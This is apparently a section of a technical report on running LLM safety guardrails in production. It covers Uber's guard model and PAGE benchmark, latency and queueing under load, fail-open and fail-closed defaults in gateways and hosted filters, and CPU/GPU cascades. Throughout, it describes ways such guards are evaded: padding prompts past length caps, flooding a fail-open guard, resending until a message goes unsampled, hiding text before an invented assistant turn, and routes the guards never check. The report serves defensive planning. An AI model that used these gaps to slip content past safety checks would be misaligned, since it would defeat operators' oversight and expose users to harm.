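Uber's check outputs a single token, so almost all its time goes into reading the prompt. In Kazemi Rad and colleagues' test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b wrote about 199 tokens per check at its lowest reasoning setting.

The model can read prompts faster by reusing stored results. Every prompt begins with the same instructions and policy, which make up about 93% of the input tokens in Uber's traffic. In a 1,000-token prompt with that mix, the model would process the 930 shared tokens once and only 70 new tokens for each later message. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* notes that this method speeds up reading prompts but not writing answers, so it suits a guardrail that gives one-word verdicts much better than one that writes out its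 reasoning.

The stored results for each token depend on all the tokens before it, so the policy has to come first and stay exactly the same. If a developer put the user's message or the current time at the top, the model would have to process the whole policy again for every check. With the policy first, making it longer adds little time to each check.

Dynamo can also use separate GPUs for reading prompts and writing answers. In Uber's version, each GPU worker instead reads the prompt and writes the single-token answer. The front end runs separately on CPUs, so Uber can add front ends or GPUs independently. Pal and colleagues say this design cut latency by about 30% compared with the company's earlier, general-purpose servers.

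The length cap limits delay and memory use. Given the model's architecture, stored results take about 98 KB per token at 16-bit precision, so a prompt at the cap needs about 400 MB. A prompt at the model's full context length of 128,000 tokens would need about 13 GB.

In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, 85.7% had fewer than 1,000 tokens and 2.1% exceeded the cap. Pal and colleagues do not explain what the application does when the guardrail rejects a prompt for length. If the application lets the message through, an attacker could avoid the check by adding filler text. If it refuses the message, Uber turns away more messages for length than the guardrail wrongly blocks, since the company reports a false-block rate below 1%. A site that checks long letters or reports would need to raise the cap or split each document.

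### The load test

The engineers tested one GPU at 5 to 50 checks per second but do not name its type. Median latency stayed between 19 and 25 ms, and P90 latency between 57 and 61 ms. P99 latency rose from 77 ms at 5 checks per second to 104 ms at 50, passing 100 ms at 30. A site that wants 99% of its checks to finish within 100 ms would need to keep the load on that GPU below 30 checks per second.

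The GPU was less than 65% busy throughout the test. Uber did not publish results above 50 checks per second, so the test doesn't show when the GPU becomes overloaded or what happens to unchecked messages at that point.

Fifty checks per second is enough for 25 exchanges per second, each with an input and an output check. That is 90,000 exchanges an hour, probably far more than a single hospital's assistant would handle. However, the measurements cover only the call to the model, not network or application delays.

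### What a list of allowed requests added

Pal and colleagues built a benchmark called PAGE to measure how much the policy text matters. It has 2,180 messages for four simulated agents that handle office files and email, workplace chat, banking and travel. These four roles come from AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark for attacks on AI agents. The main results use 2,000 messages, of which 1,004 are legitimate, 500 are attacks and 496 are off topic.

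The same model judged every message with five different policy texts.

| Policy text | Accuracy | Attacks blocked | Off-topic messages blocked | False approvals | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| List of allowed requests and replies | 93.2% | 96.8% | 83.3% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| The same list after one revision | 95.9% | 97.0% | 93.5% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
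| List of forbidden ones only | 71.2% | 87.2% | 14.5% | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 94.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 2.0% | 8.2% |

The false-approval rate is the false-negative rate, and the false-block rate is the false-positive rate, with off-topic messages counted as violations. To revise the entries, the engineers read the model's mistakes and reworded those that were too broad or unclear.

With the revised list, the guardrail caught 202 more messages than with the general description. About 180 of these were off topic and about 22 were attacks. Missed attacks still fell from 37 to 15, but an organisation that lets its assistant answer off-topic questions would benefit much less than the headline figures suggest.

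The forbidden list did badly on its own because nobody can list everything an agent isn't meant to do. Using both lists caught the most violations but more than doubled the false blocks. Half of PAGE's messages are violations, which makes adding the forbidden list look better than it would be in practice. If only 1% of messages were violations, adding it would block about 170 more legitimate messages for each extra violation it caught. Pal and colleagues' preference for the allowed list alone therefore makes sense for ordinary traffic.

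PAGE also includes 180 messages that combine a legitimate request with a forbidden one. With the revised list, the guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. Blocking them is safer than approving them, but if a user adds one off-topic question to a valid booking request, the guardrail will probably block the whole message.

### How far to trust the benchmark

Uber's engineers built the guardrail, designed the benchmark and reported the results, so they have an interest in good scores. They released PAGE and the lists, so others can check much of the work, but they kept the exact production prompt secret.

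They also labelled PAGE's messages using the same lists of allowed requests that they gave the guardrail, so the benchmark measures how well the model applies a list, but not whether the list is right. It is also hard for a model that has only a general description, because most of the off-topic messages would be reasonable if sent to a different agent. For example, one asks the travel agent for a bank transfer.

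Much of the text is synthetic. Of the 2,076 messages written around the four agents, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 972, templates produced 582, 288 are requests moved from one agent to another, and 234 come from AgentDojo's own tasks. The engineers generated most of the attacks from templates because Claude refused to write them.

Attacks built from templates are probably easier to recognise than attacks written by a determined person. With the revised list, the deployed model let through 3% of PAGE's attacks, against 15% of the generic attacks in the earlier comparison. The policy texts may also have differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the model would probably miss more than 3% of real attacks.

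Another concern is that the engineers revised the list after seeing mistakes on the same messages they used for scoring. As a check, they split PAGE in half, revised the list using one half and scored it on the other. Accuracy was 92.4% for the original list on the first half and 96.0% for the revised list on the second, which is reassuringly close to the main result. However, about 17% of the main messages are duplicates and many others share templates, so the second half was not entirely new to the engineers unless they kept similar messages together when splitting the set.

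They also asked several language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, to attack the guardrail over multiple turns. Once the attackers knew a guardrail was there, also knowing which model it used didn't help them. This result is useful for operators of open-weight models, which anyone can download and study. Knowing the exact list of allowed requests helped the attackers most, but the guardrail still blocked over 85% of the strongest attacker's attempts.

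The attacking models refused to write 17% to 71% of the opening attacks, so the test may understate what a willing attacker could do. The test also doesn't cover attacks calculated directly from the downloaded weights.

### Similar evidence from Microsoft

Microsoft researchers found a similar benefit from describing an agent's job in a structured way. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) asked a large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to sort 887 synthetic interactions into legitimate requests, innocent off-topic requests, deliberate misuse and attacks. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four classes.

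Without any information about the agent, the model scored 43%. Giving it the agent's settings and the organisation's policies raised the score only to 45%. When the researchers first condensed the same material into a profile of the agent's purpose, tasks, tools, data and limits, the score rose to 79%. For off-topic requests, F1 rose from 8% with the raw documents to 76% with the profile. Pasting a policy manual into the prompt without condensing it may therefore help little.

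Copty and colleagues suggest that a large model could write the profile once and a smaller, faster model could then check every message, but they leave testing the smaller model to future work. Uber's results make the idea more plausible, because its model uses only 3.3 billion parameters per token and performed much better with a written list.

The Microsoft team also tested the profile on over 10,000 recorded AgentDojo runs, most with hostile instructions hidden in the material the agent read. Unlike Uber's guardrail, the monitor in this test, based on GPT-4o, received the agent's actions as well as its final answer. Its score ranked a successful attack above another run 94.9% of the time with the profile and 89.7% with the agent's raw settings. At the standard threshold, however, about a quarter of its alarms were false, compared with 4% for AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that caught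 nearly as many attacks.

### Results in live use, and what a smaller site can copy

In production, Uber reports a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2% across its agents. Pal and colleagues don't say how many messages these rates are based on. They also don't say whether the false-allow rate is a share of violations, as in PAGE, or of all traffic. If it is a share of all traffic and only 1% of messages are violations, a guardrail that approved everything would also have a false-allow rate below 2%.

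To find mistakes in live traffic, a stronger model judges messages without access to the guardrail's verdicts. People review the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree. A new policy must pass tests on held-out messages and get human approval. It first runs in the background without blocking anything, then on a limited share of traffic, and engineers can restore the old policy if something goes wrong.

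Few hospitals have the staff or equipment for a setup like Uber's. In an earlier account of its machine-learning platform, Uber reported more than 5,000 models in production and 10 million predictions per second at peak. JavaOne's *Running GPU-Accelerated AI Inference from Java at Uber Scale* (2026) describes individual Uber services that handle more than 10,000 requests per second.

A smaller site can still copy Uber's main ideas. Prefix reuse is a single setting in vLLM, and writing a list of allowed requests needs no extra hardware. The model is harder to run because its weights take up about 30.5 GB at 8 bits, nearly twice the memory of the 16 GB card that can run Shieldstral. Uber can also send requests to another worker when a GPU fails, which a hospital with only one GPU cannot do.

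## A small model on one GPU as requests increase

Uber's load test ended before the GPU was overloaded. In *Serve Now or Improve Later?*, Wei, Qian and colleagues (2026) pushed a small model past its limit, running IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite 3B on one Nvidia A100. The share of requests that failed or missed a two-second deadline rose from 16.7% at 40 requests per second to 86.8% at 50.

None of those requests failed outright, and failures began only at 60 requests per second. An operator who watched only for errors would not have noticed that almost nine in ten requests missed the deadline.

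The slowdown was modest. P99 latency rose from 2.14 seconds at 40 requests per second to 2.73 seconds at 50, so with a three-second deadline, no more than about 1% of requests would have been late in either run. Most requests slowed down together and began to exceed two seconds at about the same load.

Wei and colleagues did only one run at each rate, which is too little to locate the limit exactly. They also tested only how fast a general model serves requests, so their results don't show how well a guard model judges them. A guard that outputs a single token needs less computation per request, and Pal and colleagues measured much shorter delays at Uber.

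Many sites will never receive 40 checks per second. If a guardrail checks every message and every reply, reaching that rate would take about 1,200 people each sending one message a minute. Smaller GPUs reach their limits at much lower rates. *Bench360* (2025) simulated users who each sent 12 requests a minute, with prompts of about 320 tokens and answers of about 32. On Nvidia's A10 and L4 cards, the server typically saturated at 16 to 32 users, or roughly three to six requests per second. On the A30, the best serving program still handled 64 users.

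Sharing the GPU lowers the limit further. In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues ran two models on two serving programs and gave part of an A100 to background work while requests rose briefly to 40 per second. When background work took a tenth of the GPU, bad requests stayed within 1% in every run. When it took half, they averaged between 38% and 84%, depending on the model and program. A guard that shares a GPU with the assistant could lose capacity in the same way during a rush of messages, when both models are busy at once.

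### Why checks are late before the server is full

Suppose a server can complete 50 checks per second, one at a time and in order of arrival. No message would wait if one arrived exactly every 25 milliseconds and each check took exactly 20. In practice, queues form even when the server has spare capacity on average, because messages arrive in clumps and some take longer to check than others.

The simplest standard queueing model, M/M/1, treats both the gaps between arrivals and the checking times as random. The chance that a check takes longer than t seconds, including its wait, is exp(−(capacity − arrivals) × t). The table uses a deadline of 0.25 seconds. Its last column assumes a guard with 80% recall and an application that fails open when a verdict is late.

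| Checks arriving per second | Average time per check | Late checks | Harmful content caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 s | 0.2% | 80% |
| 40 | 0.1 s | 8% | 73% |
| 45 | 0.2 s | 29% | 57% |
| 49 | 1 s | 78% | 18% |

The guard recognises harm equally well in every row, but the share of its verdicts that arrive in time changes. The guardrail's real recall is the guard's recall multiplied by that share. To keep late checks below 1%, this site would have to limit incoming requests to about 31 per second, or 62% of capacity.

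Above 50 arrivals per second, the queue grows. One minute at 60 per second leaves 600 checks waiting, which is 12 seconds of work. If arrivals then drop to 40 per second, the server needs another minute to catch up, and nearly every check in those two minutes would be late.

One assumption in the queueing model makes its estimated waits too long. A guard that writes one token takes a fairly steady time per check, and steadier check times mean shorter queues. If every check took exactly 20 milliseconds, the average wait at 40 arrivals per second would be 40 milliseconds instead of 80.

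It is too optimistic in another way, because it assumes that harmful messages are no more likely to be late than harmless ones. Jailbreaks are often long, so they take longer to process. Someone who knows that the guardrail fails open could also flood it and then send a harmful request.

More detailed models can help with planning. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference* (2026) also accounts for the memory each request occupies. In tests on a single GPU with fixed ratios of prompt length to answer length, its model predicted the highest sustainable request rate to within 10% of the measured rate.

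### Batching and repeated requests

Servers usually group several requests into a batch and run them through the model together, which uses the GPU more efficiently. *SLIM* (2026) measured the effect of batching on four language models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. For small batches, throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of requests. It then levelled off, well before the GPU ran out of memory, while each request took longer and longer. Raising the batch limit beyond that point therefore makes checks slower and adds hardly any capacity.

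Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, load-tested a guard model. GLiNER Guard, which is not the GLiGuard model described earlier, labels a text in one pass without generating any text. Its compact versions have about 146 million parameters. On one A100, they handled 51 to 54 requests per second when processing them one at a time, at about 20 milliseconds each. With batching, the compact model handled 193 per second, almost four times as many, and 99% of requests finished in under a second. But the slowest checks may have taken far longer than 20 milliseconds, so a site with a tight deadline would have to use smaller batches and run fewer checks per second.

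A few slow requests can also use up most of a server's capacity. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that controls access to records, deciding most requests by fixed rules and sending the rest to a language model. With 300 simultaneous requests, a tenth of which went to the language model, throughput fell from 232 to 42 requests per second. Median latency was still only 27.7 milliseconds, but P95 and P99 latency were close to two seconds, so a dashboard showing only medians would not have shown the delays.

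Retries can turn a busy period into an overload. Suppose an application resends each late check once, while the server still finishes the original. The extra checks lengthen the queue, so more checks miss the deadline and the application resends those too. In the simple model, the queue keeps growing once original traffic passes about 37 checks per second, although the server could keep up with almost 50 without retries. The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which the application waits longer after each failed attempt before retrying.

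When a request repeats earlier text and the policy and model version are unchanged, the system can reuse the stored verdict instead of running the guard again.

People who wait for an answer before typing again also limit the load. *LLMRunner* (2026), a tool for testing language-model servers, can simulate a fixed number of such users, which keeps the queue from exceeding that number. It can also send requests at a set average rate however slow the server becomes, as Wei and colleagues did. The first test resembles people using an office chat assistant, and the second resembles a program feeding in thousands of documents. A site that expects both kinds of use should run both tests, because a test with only users who wait can miss an overload.

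### What to do when the guard can't keep up

The next table compares seven responses for the same simple server at 49 checks per second, again with a 0.25-second deadline and 80% recall. It excludes the guard's ordinary false alarms. Content whose check misses the deadline passes unchecked, except in the rows for failing closed and waiting.

| Response | Harmful messages stopped | Effect on users |
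|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 18% | No refusals |
| Fail closed | 96% | 78% of all messages refused without a verdict |
| Wait for every verdict | 80% | Average check takes 1 s, slowest 1% over 4.6 s |
| Check a random 80% of messages | 60% | No refusals |
| Drop checks that have waited 0.2 s | 73% | No refusals |
| Halve the text, doubling the speed | Up to 80% | No refusals |
| Switch to a guard with 70% recall and three times the speed | 70% | No refusals |

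Dropping expired checks is probably the best first step, since it needs no new model and skips no checks when there are few requests. A server that finishes every check spends most of its time on verdicts that arrive too late to use. If it drops any check that has waited 0.2 seconds, the share of checks without a timely verdict falls from 78% to about 8%. Even at 60 checks per second, which is more than the server can handle, about 80% would finish in time.

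**Failing open or closed.** Some content will miss its check whatever the site does, and the application must then pass it (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Failing closed makes sense when a miss would do permanent damage. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that stops programmers from sending confidential material to AI coding tools, blocks a prompt if its classifier exceeds a time limit (ten seconds by default), returns an error or gives an answer the filter can't read. According to the paper, this is because leaked data can't be recovered, whereas a false alarm only inconveniences a developer.

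That reasoning doesn't apply in every setting. When a doctor needs to check a drug interaction in an emergency, a refusal can cause harm, as can a bad answer. Failing closed also gives attackers another target. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* cites research in which a string of about 30 characters, planted in a shared prompt template, made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of the requests containing it.

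The same article describes a failure in which every user request was refused for forty minutes because the safety classifier had timed out, even though the main model was working. It names no company, so this is an illustration rather than a documented outage. The article plausibly attributes the failure to a programmer who wrote general error-handling code without realising that it would determine whether the guardrail failed open or closed.

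A site can vary the rule by task. For example, it could fail closed before an agent sends an email or changes a record, and fail open when someone asks for help with a paragraph. It can still put content that passes unchecked into a second queue for later checking. A late check can't undo the exposure, but it lets staff see what got through.

**Queueing requests** preserves the guard's full recall as long as they arrive more slowly than the GPU can check them. It suits work where nobody is waiting for the result, such as overnight document processing. Users of a live assistant might tolerate an average delay of one second, but delays keep growing for as long as traffic stays above 50 checks per second.

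**Sampling.** In the example, checking four messages in five catches more than three times as much harm as trying to check them all and failing open. At 100 messages per second, the server could check 40% of them and catch about 29% of the harm. With random sampling, the operator knows what share of messages is checked, but a persistent user can resend a harmful request until it goes unchecked. Choosing messages by risk, such as checking everything from new accounts, would make it harder to get through by resending.

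Sampling can also apply to parts of an answer. *Trust The Typical* (2026) describes a guard, built into the vLLM serving program, that checks batches of partly written answers and stops the unsafe ones. Checking less often saves computing power, but the main model writes more text before the guard can stop it.

**Shortening the input.** Gateways, the programs that route an organisation's traffic to its models, often check only part of a conversation. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* describes a plug-in that usually sends only the last user message to the filter. AISIX, a gateway from API7, checks the whole request by default but can be set to check only the latest turn. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* gives a reason unrelated to speed: many programs resend the whole conversation each time, so one old message that breaks a rule would keep blocking every new one.

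But the main model still receives the earlier messages, so a harmful request spread over several turns could get through, as with Uber's guardrail. Under AISIX's rule, the latest turn starts after the last assistant message, so a program that writes its own conversation history could put harmful text before an invented assistant reply, and the check would skip it.

Leaving out retrieved documents might improve a guardrail's verdicts on the user's own words. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guardrails and found that adding even one harmless, irrelevant document to the text changed some verdicts and made the guardrails noticeably less reliable. But hostile instructions hidden in an omitted document would reach the main model unchecked.

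**Switching to a smaller guard.** In the simple model, a smaller guard with 70% recall that can run 150 checks per second catches more harm than the better guard once traffic passes about 42 checks per second. The smaller guard has to be in memory already, because loading it during a traffic spike takes too long. At 16 bits per parameter, a model the size of the compact GLiNER Guard needs only about 0.3 GB.

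Minko and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much quality a small guard loses. Processing requests one at a time, YuFeng-XGuard, with 8 billion parameters, handled 20 per second and averaged an F1 of 86.4%. The fastest GLiNER Guard handled 54 and averaged 74.3%. But WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, handled only 1.3 and averaged 80.9%. A site that runs WildGuard could check requests faster and more accurately with a guard of similar size, so it should compare the speed of large guards before moving to a small one. It could also combine a small guard and a large one in a cascade.

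A second GPU helps most if it is ready before a burst of requests begins. Wei and colleagues simulated a one-minute burst of 120 requests per second. With one GPU serving throughout, 65.4% of requests in the burst missed their two-second deadline. When the system started up a second GPU at the beginning of the burst, the GPU took 34.7 seconds to become ready, and 44.0% of requests still missed the deadline. With 90 seconds' warning, no requests missed it.

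A crashed guard also takes time to restart. In the same paper, starting a model from scratch took 70 seconds on average. At 50 checks per second, that would leave 3,500 checks without a verdict, so even a site with light traffic has to choose between failing open and failing closed.

### Hosted filters that fail open

Microsoft's hosted filter fails open, meaning that a request completes without filtering if the filter is down or too slow, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The application still receives the usual success code. The only sign of the failure is an error entry in the content_filter_results field, with the message "The contents are not filtered". An application will treat the unchecked answer like a checked one unless it looks for this entry, as Microsoft advises developers to do.

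Microsoft's *Content filtering* page included the rule by October 2024, and a November 2025 page gave the same rule for Microsoft's wider catalogue of models. Both pages omit the final "s" from the field's name when they describe this failure, so developers should test which name their version returns.

Google made a similar choice for Model Armor, its filter for prompts and responses. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the check and continues if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. Google warns that this can occasionally expose unscreened content. If the customer has set the filter to block violations, the platform still reports configuration errors, such as missing permissions or an exceeded quota.

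Hosted checks also have capacity limits. AWS's *Quotas*, for Amazon's European cloud, lists a default limit of 1,500 guardrail calls a minute per account and region, or 25 per second. Amazon may also reject a sudden burst of calls even when the total for the minute is below the limit. A system that uses a cloud guard therefore still needs a plan for missing verdicts.

### Defaults that differ between gateways

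If an organisation connects its self-hosted guard through a gateway, the gateway's settings determine what happens when the guard returns no verdict. Redpanda's gateway rejects the request if it can't complete a check. MuleSoft's connection to Amazon's guardrails waits five seconds by default and then rejects the request, although an administrator can set it to let the request through instead.

LiteLLM, another gateway, has different defaults for different guards. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes a connection that fails closed when it can't reach the guard, while LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes one that fails open after a default limit of 30 seconds. A team that replaced the first guard with the second without changing the default settings would switch from failing closed to failing open.

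Fiddler's guard, which also works with LiteLLM, has separate settings for two kinds of failure. If the gateway can't reach Fiddler's server, it blocks the content by default. If the server responds but its internal check fails or times out, the content is let through by default. An overloaded guard is more likely to be slow than unreachable, so the second setting probably matters more under heavy load. A site that tests its guardrail only by disconnecting the server would see content blocked and might wrongly conclude that the same happens under load.

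Defaults can also change with an upgrade. Until version 0.11.0, AISIX let requests through by default when it couldn't reach a guard. It now blocks them by default. The upgrade can have the opposite effect on its built-in filters for keywords and personal data. Earlier versions ignored the fail-open setting on these filters. If an operator had switched it on, it takes effect after the upgrade, and the gateway starts to pass requests that it can't read. API7 recommends reviewing those settings before upgrading.

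### Content that never reaches the guard

Some content goes unchecked even when the guard is working and has spare capacity. AISIX doesn't screen uploaded or downloaded files, even if the operator sets it to fail closed, and its usage records don't mark the missing check. Google's integration doesn't screen documents such as PDFs, although developers can send them to Model Armor separately.

AISIX also doesn't check the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Some of its routes used to, so a rule that once blocked a forbidden term in the reasoning may no longer do so. agentgateway's *Google Model Armor* describes a gateway that by default checks only the message text of a response. It skips the check if the part of the response it is set to examine contains no text.

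Other gaps come from how an operator connects the guard. In AISIX, a guardrail checks nothing until the operator attaches it to a model, team or other part of the system. If the operator attaches one to a single model and later puts that model in a group, requests addressed to the group bypass the guardrail unless the operator attaches it to the group as well.

AISIX records a reason when a guard fails open and keeps a running count that can trigger an alert. But API7 warns that an empty record doesn't prove the gateway screened everything. For example, the operator can let streamed answers through once they exceed the gateway's buffer, and the gateway doesn't count these as bypasses.

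A site can find many of these gaps by sending a harmless test phrase that the guard is configured to block through every route it uses: chat, file upload, agent tools and model groups. It should repeat the test with the guard switched off, then with the guard running but slowed past its deadline. For everyday monitoring, it can compare the number of requests the main model handled with the number of verdicts the guard returned in time.

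## Guardrails that run without a GPU

A site with no GPU, or with a busy one, can run a guardrail on ordinary processors (CPUs). Simple CPU classifiers do nearly as well as GPU models on attacks that resemble their training data, but they miss most unfamiliar attacks. Their confidence in the wrong answer is often so high that the input is never passed to a better guard placed behind them.

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested both situations with GuardChain, a three-stage cascade. Text rules first block prompts that contain known attack phrases or suspicious commands. A classifier on the CPU then scores the remaining prompts and decides the clear cases. Uncertain prompts go to Mamba-130M, a language model with 130 million parameters that runs on a GPU.

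### Scoring a prompt by its words

The CPU classifiers work from a list of up to about 20,000 words, word pairs and fragments of words. For each entry, the software calculates a TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) score, which is high if the term is frequent in the prompt but rare across the training texts. The word "jailbreak" therefore counts for much more than a common word like "the".

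A classifier then learns from labelled examples how to turn these numbers into a score. The simplest classifier in the paper, a linear support vector machine (SVM), multiplies each term's number by a weight and adds up the results. LightGBM, the most accurate, combines many small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers. The researchers also gave the classifiers eight simple measurements, such as the prompt's length and its share of capital letters.

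A term that never appeared in the training data has no weight, so the classifier ignores it. If an attack uses mostly new vocabulary, the score depends on the ordinary words around it, and those look safe.

### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Majhi and colleagues collected 43,523 different prompts, 55% of them malicious, from nine public sources. For the familiar test, they mixed all nine sources, then trained and tested on separate parts of the mixture. For the unfamiliar test, they trained on four sources and tested on 3,296 prompts from the other five.

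| Model | Hardware | F1, familiar | F1, unfamiliar | Recall, unfamiliar | Time per check | Cost per million checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (words) | CPU | 0.964 | 0.424 | 27% | 3.4 ms | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | CPU | 0.968 | 0.412 | 26% | 49.4 ms | $2.77 |
| Mamba-130M | GPU | 0.960 | 0.981 | 98% | 24.3 ms | $6.80 |
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | GPU | 0.974 | 0.795 | 67% | 48.5 ms | $13.54 |

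On familiar data, LightGBM scored within one point of the fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma model at about a fifth of the cost. It caught 96% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of safe prompts.

The two models took almost the same time per check, so the saving comes entirely from the price of the machines. The researchers multiplied each model's time by the hourly rent of an Amazon server, $0.202 for the CPU machine and $1.006 for the GPU machine, but did not run the models on those servers. They also timed requests one at a time rather than in batches, which makes GPUs look expensive. The SVM is stronger evidence for CPUs, since it was 14 times faster than Gemma and scored only one point lower.

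On unfamiliar data, every CPU classifier had an F1 below 0.43. Recall is the better measure because 3,196 of the 3,296 prompts were attacks, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.985. Meta's PromptGuard scored 0.984 this way, flagging all 100 safe prompts.

The unfamiliar sources include HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which consist of plain harmful requests, whereas much of the training data is jailbreak templates. The classifiers were therefore tested on a different kind of attack from the one they had learned. A site could easily make the same mistake by training its guard on a public jailbreak collection.

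### Attacks that never reach the GPU

GuardChain's CPU stage gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1. It blocks prompts above 0.65, lets through those below 0.35 and sends the rest to a second check. An attack that scores 0.1 therefore reaches the main model without a second check.

The researchers added the stages one at a time on the unfamiliar test.

| Stages | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Recall | F1 |
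|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text rules | 1 | 3,195 | 0.03% | 0.001 |
| Rules and LightGBM | 889 | 2,307 | 27.8% | 0.435 |
| Rules, LightGBM and Mamba | 1,286 | 1,910 | 40.2% | 0.573 |
| The same plus Granite Guardian 2B | 1,287 | 1,909 | 40.3% | 0.573 |

Majhi and colleagues report that 72% of the attacks received confident "safe" verdicts and so never reached the GPU. But that 72% counts all 2,307 attacks missed by the version with no GPU stage. Adding Mamba as the GPU stage caught 397 of them and raised F1 from 0.435 to 0.573. LightGBM must have been uncertain about at least those 397 for them to reach Mamba, so the share that never reached the GPU must be lower than 72%.

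Mamba received about 669 prompts and added 397 catches, so it missed at most 272 of the attacks it received. We therefore estimate that between 1,638 and 1,910 attacks, or 51% to 60% of the total, never reached Mamba and so bypassed the GPU. This is a smaller share than the headline figure suggests.

The last row of the table shows why a better final stage helps little. Granite Guardian had an F1 of 0.901 when it checked every prompt. As a fourth stage, it caught only one extra attack because it received only the few prompts that Mamba was unsure about. If the early stages wrongly clear a share m of attacks, the cascade's recall cannot exceed 1 − m, even with a perfect guard at the end.

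Sending more prompts to the GPU recovers some of the loss. Widening the range of scores treated as uncertain from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65 raised F1 on unfamiliar attacks from 0.478 to 0.573. However, the range has to suit the classifier. On a separate set of toxic comments, where LightGBM worked best with a cut-off of 0.15, the same wide range sent 99.5% of the texts to the GPU.

### Is the GPU model really better with new attacks?

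Mamba caught 98% of the unfamiliar attacks but also flagged 42 of the 100 safe prompts. The researchers used one version of Mamba for both tests, so its training data may have included the supposedly unfamiliar sources. Gemma, trained on only the four permitted sources, missed a third of the attacks.

In another analysis in the same paper, LightGBM scores an F1 of 0.991 on the unfamiliar test, apparently after training on all nine sources. This suggests that most of the gap comes from the training data, and that a CPU classifier can learn to detect new attacks once it has examples. The paper's results for LightGBM on deliberately altered text also conflict, with an F1 of 0.95 in one analysis and 0.35 in another.

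Its results for other developers' guards need similar caution. Llama Guard 3 1B scored exactly zero on both tests. Majhi and colleagues say this is because its categories don't include jailbreaks. That could explain a low score on jailbreak templates, but not on plain requests for violence or crime. Microsoft's engineers found that the same model caught 81% of openly malicious tasks, so a mistake in the test set-up seems more likely.

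A site can look for confident misses by sending a random sample of cleared prompts to the larger guard. Rechecking 2% of them with Mamba would add about $0.14 per million prompts at the paper's prices. Staff can use the results to estimate how many attacks the CPU stage is missing, and add the missed attacks they find to the training data.

### The cost of a cascade

The average cost of a cascade is the cost of each stage multiplied by the share of prompts that reach it:

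cost = c₁ + s₂c₂ + s₃c₃

Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of one check at each stage, and s₂ and s₃ are the shares of all prompts that reach the second and third stages. GuardChain's text rules cost almost nothing. On familiar data they blocked 17.8% of prompts, so 82.2% reached LightGBM, and 1.9% went on to Mamba. A million prompts therefore cost 0.822 × $2.77 + 0.019 × $6.80, or about $2.41, compared with $6.80 for Mamba alone.

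On unfamiliar data, nearly every prompt reached LightGBM and 20.3% went on to Mamba, which puts the cost at $4.15. Majhi and colleagues report $3.58 because they left out the cost of the LightGBM check for prompts that went on to Mamba. The saving over Mamba alone is about 39%, not the 47% their figure implies.

With these two models, a cascade is cheaper than Mamba alone if fewer than about 59% of prompts go on to the GPU. Because most traffic is safe, the saving depends on how many prompts the CPU stage clears. If a cautious operator let the CPU stage block prompts but never clear them, and 1% of traffic were attacks, about 99% of prompts would still go to the GPU and the CPU stage would cost more than it saved.

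The cascade was also slower than Mamba alone, averaging 32.8 milliseconds on familiar data compared with 24.3. It was less accurate than LightGBM alone, with an F1 of 0.911 instead of 0.968. The most likely reason is that the text rules blocked safe prompts. If they account for the whole drop, they caused roughly 400 extra false alarms among 2,756 safe prompts. Operators should test such rules on ordinary messages before turning them on.

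A site without a GPU could run Mamba on a CPU, where each check took 1.7 seconds in the researchers' test. If 1.9% of prompts needed the check, it would add only 32 milliseconds to the average wait, but each of those prompts would take 1.7 seconds longer. At the 20.3% rate for unfamiliar prompts, the average wait would rise by about 340 milliseconds, and queues would form much sooner.

### Calibration on familiar questions

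A cascade needs a first stage that can signal when it is likely to be wrong. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) measured this ability in a word-frequency classifier and in Laya-322M, an open decision model with 322 million parameters. The main test had 607 Chinese prompts, with 369 violations and 238 legitimate questions about law and compliance.

The word-frequency classifier was right 95.4% of the time, but its expected calibration error was 13.1%. After training on similar prompts, Laya was right 98.9% of the time, with a calibration error of 1.1%. It wrongly flagged one legitimate question, compared with 14 for the word-frequency classifier. Without that training, Laya wrongly flagged 85 legitimate questions, probably because many mention crimes or banned substances.

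A guard that is well calibrated on familiar prompts can still fail on new ones. Majhi and colleagues also calibrated their SVM's scores, but it still missed 73% of unfamiliar attacks. Chen also tested the guards on 2,100 broader safety questions. Training on compliance questions alone lowered Laya's accuracy on these from 60.3% to 56.8%. Mixing 458 broader examples into the training raised it to 65.1%.

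Even that is slightly worse than answering "safe" every time, which would be right for 67.0% of the questions. Based on the published counts, the best version of Laya caught about 34% of the unsafe questions and flagged 20% of the safe ones. The questions were originally multiple-choice, so some may be unusual inputs for a guard. But a hospital or bank that trained a guard on its own compliance questions would have good reason to check whether it still detected ordinary abuse.

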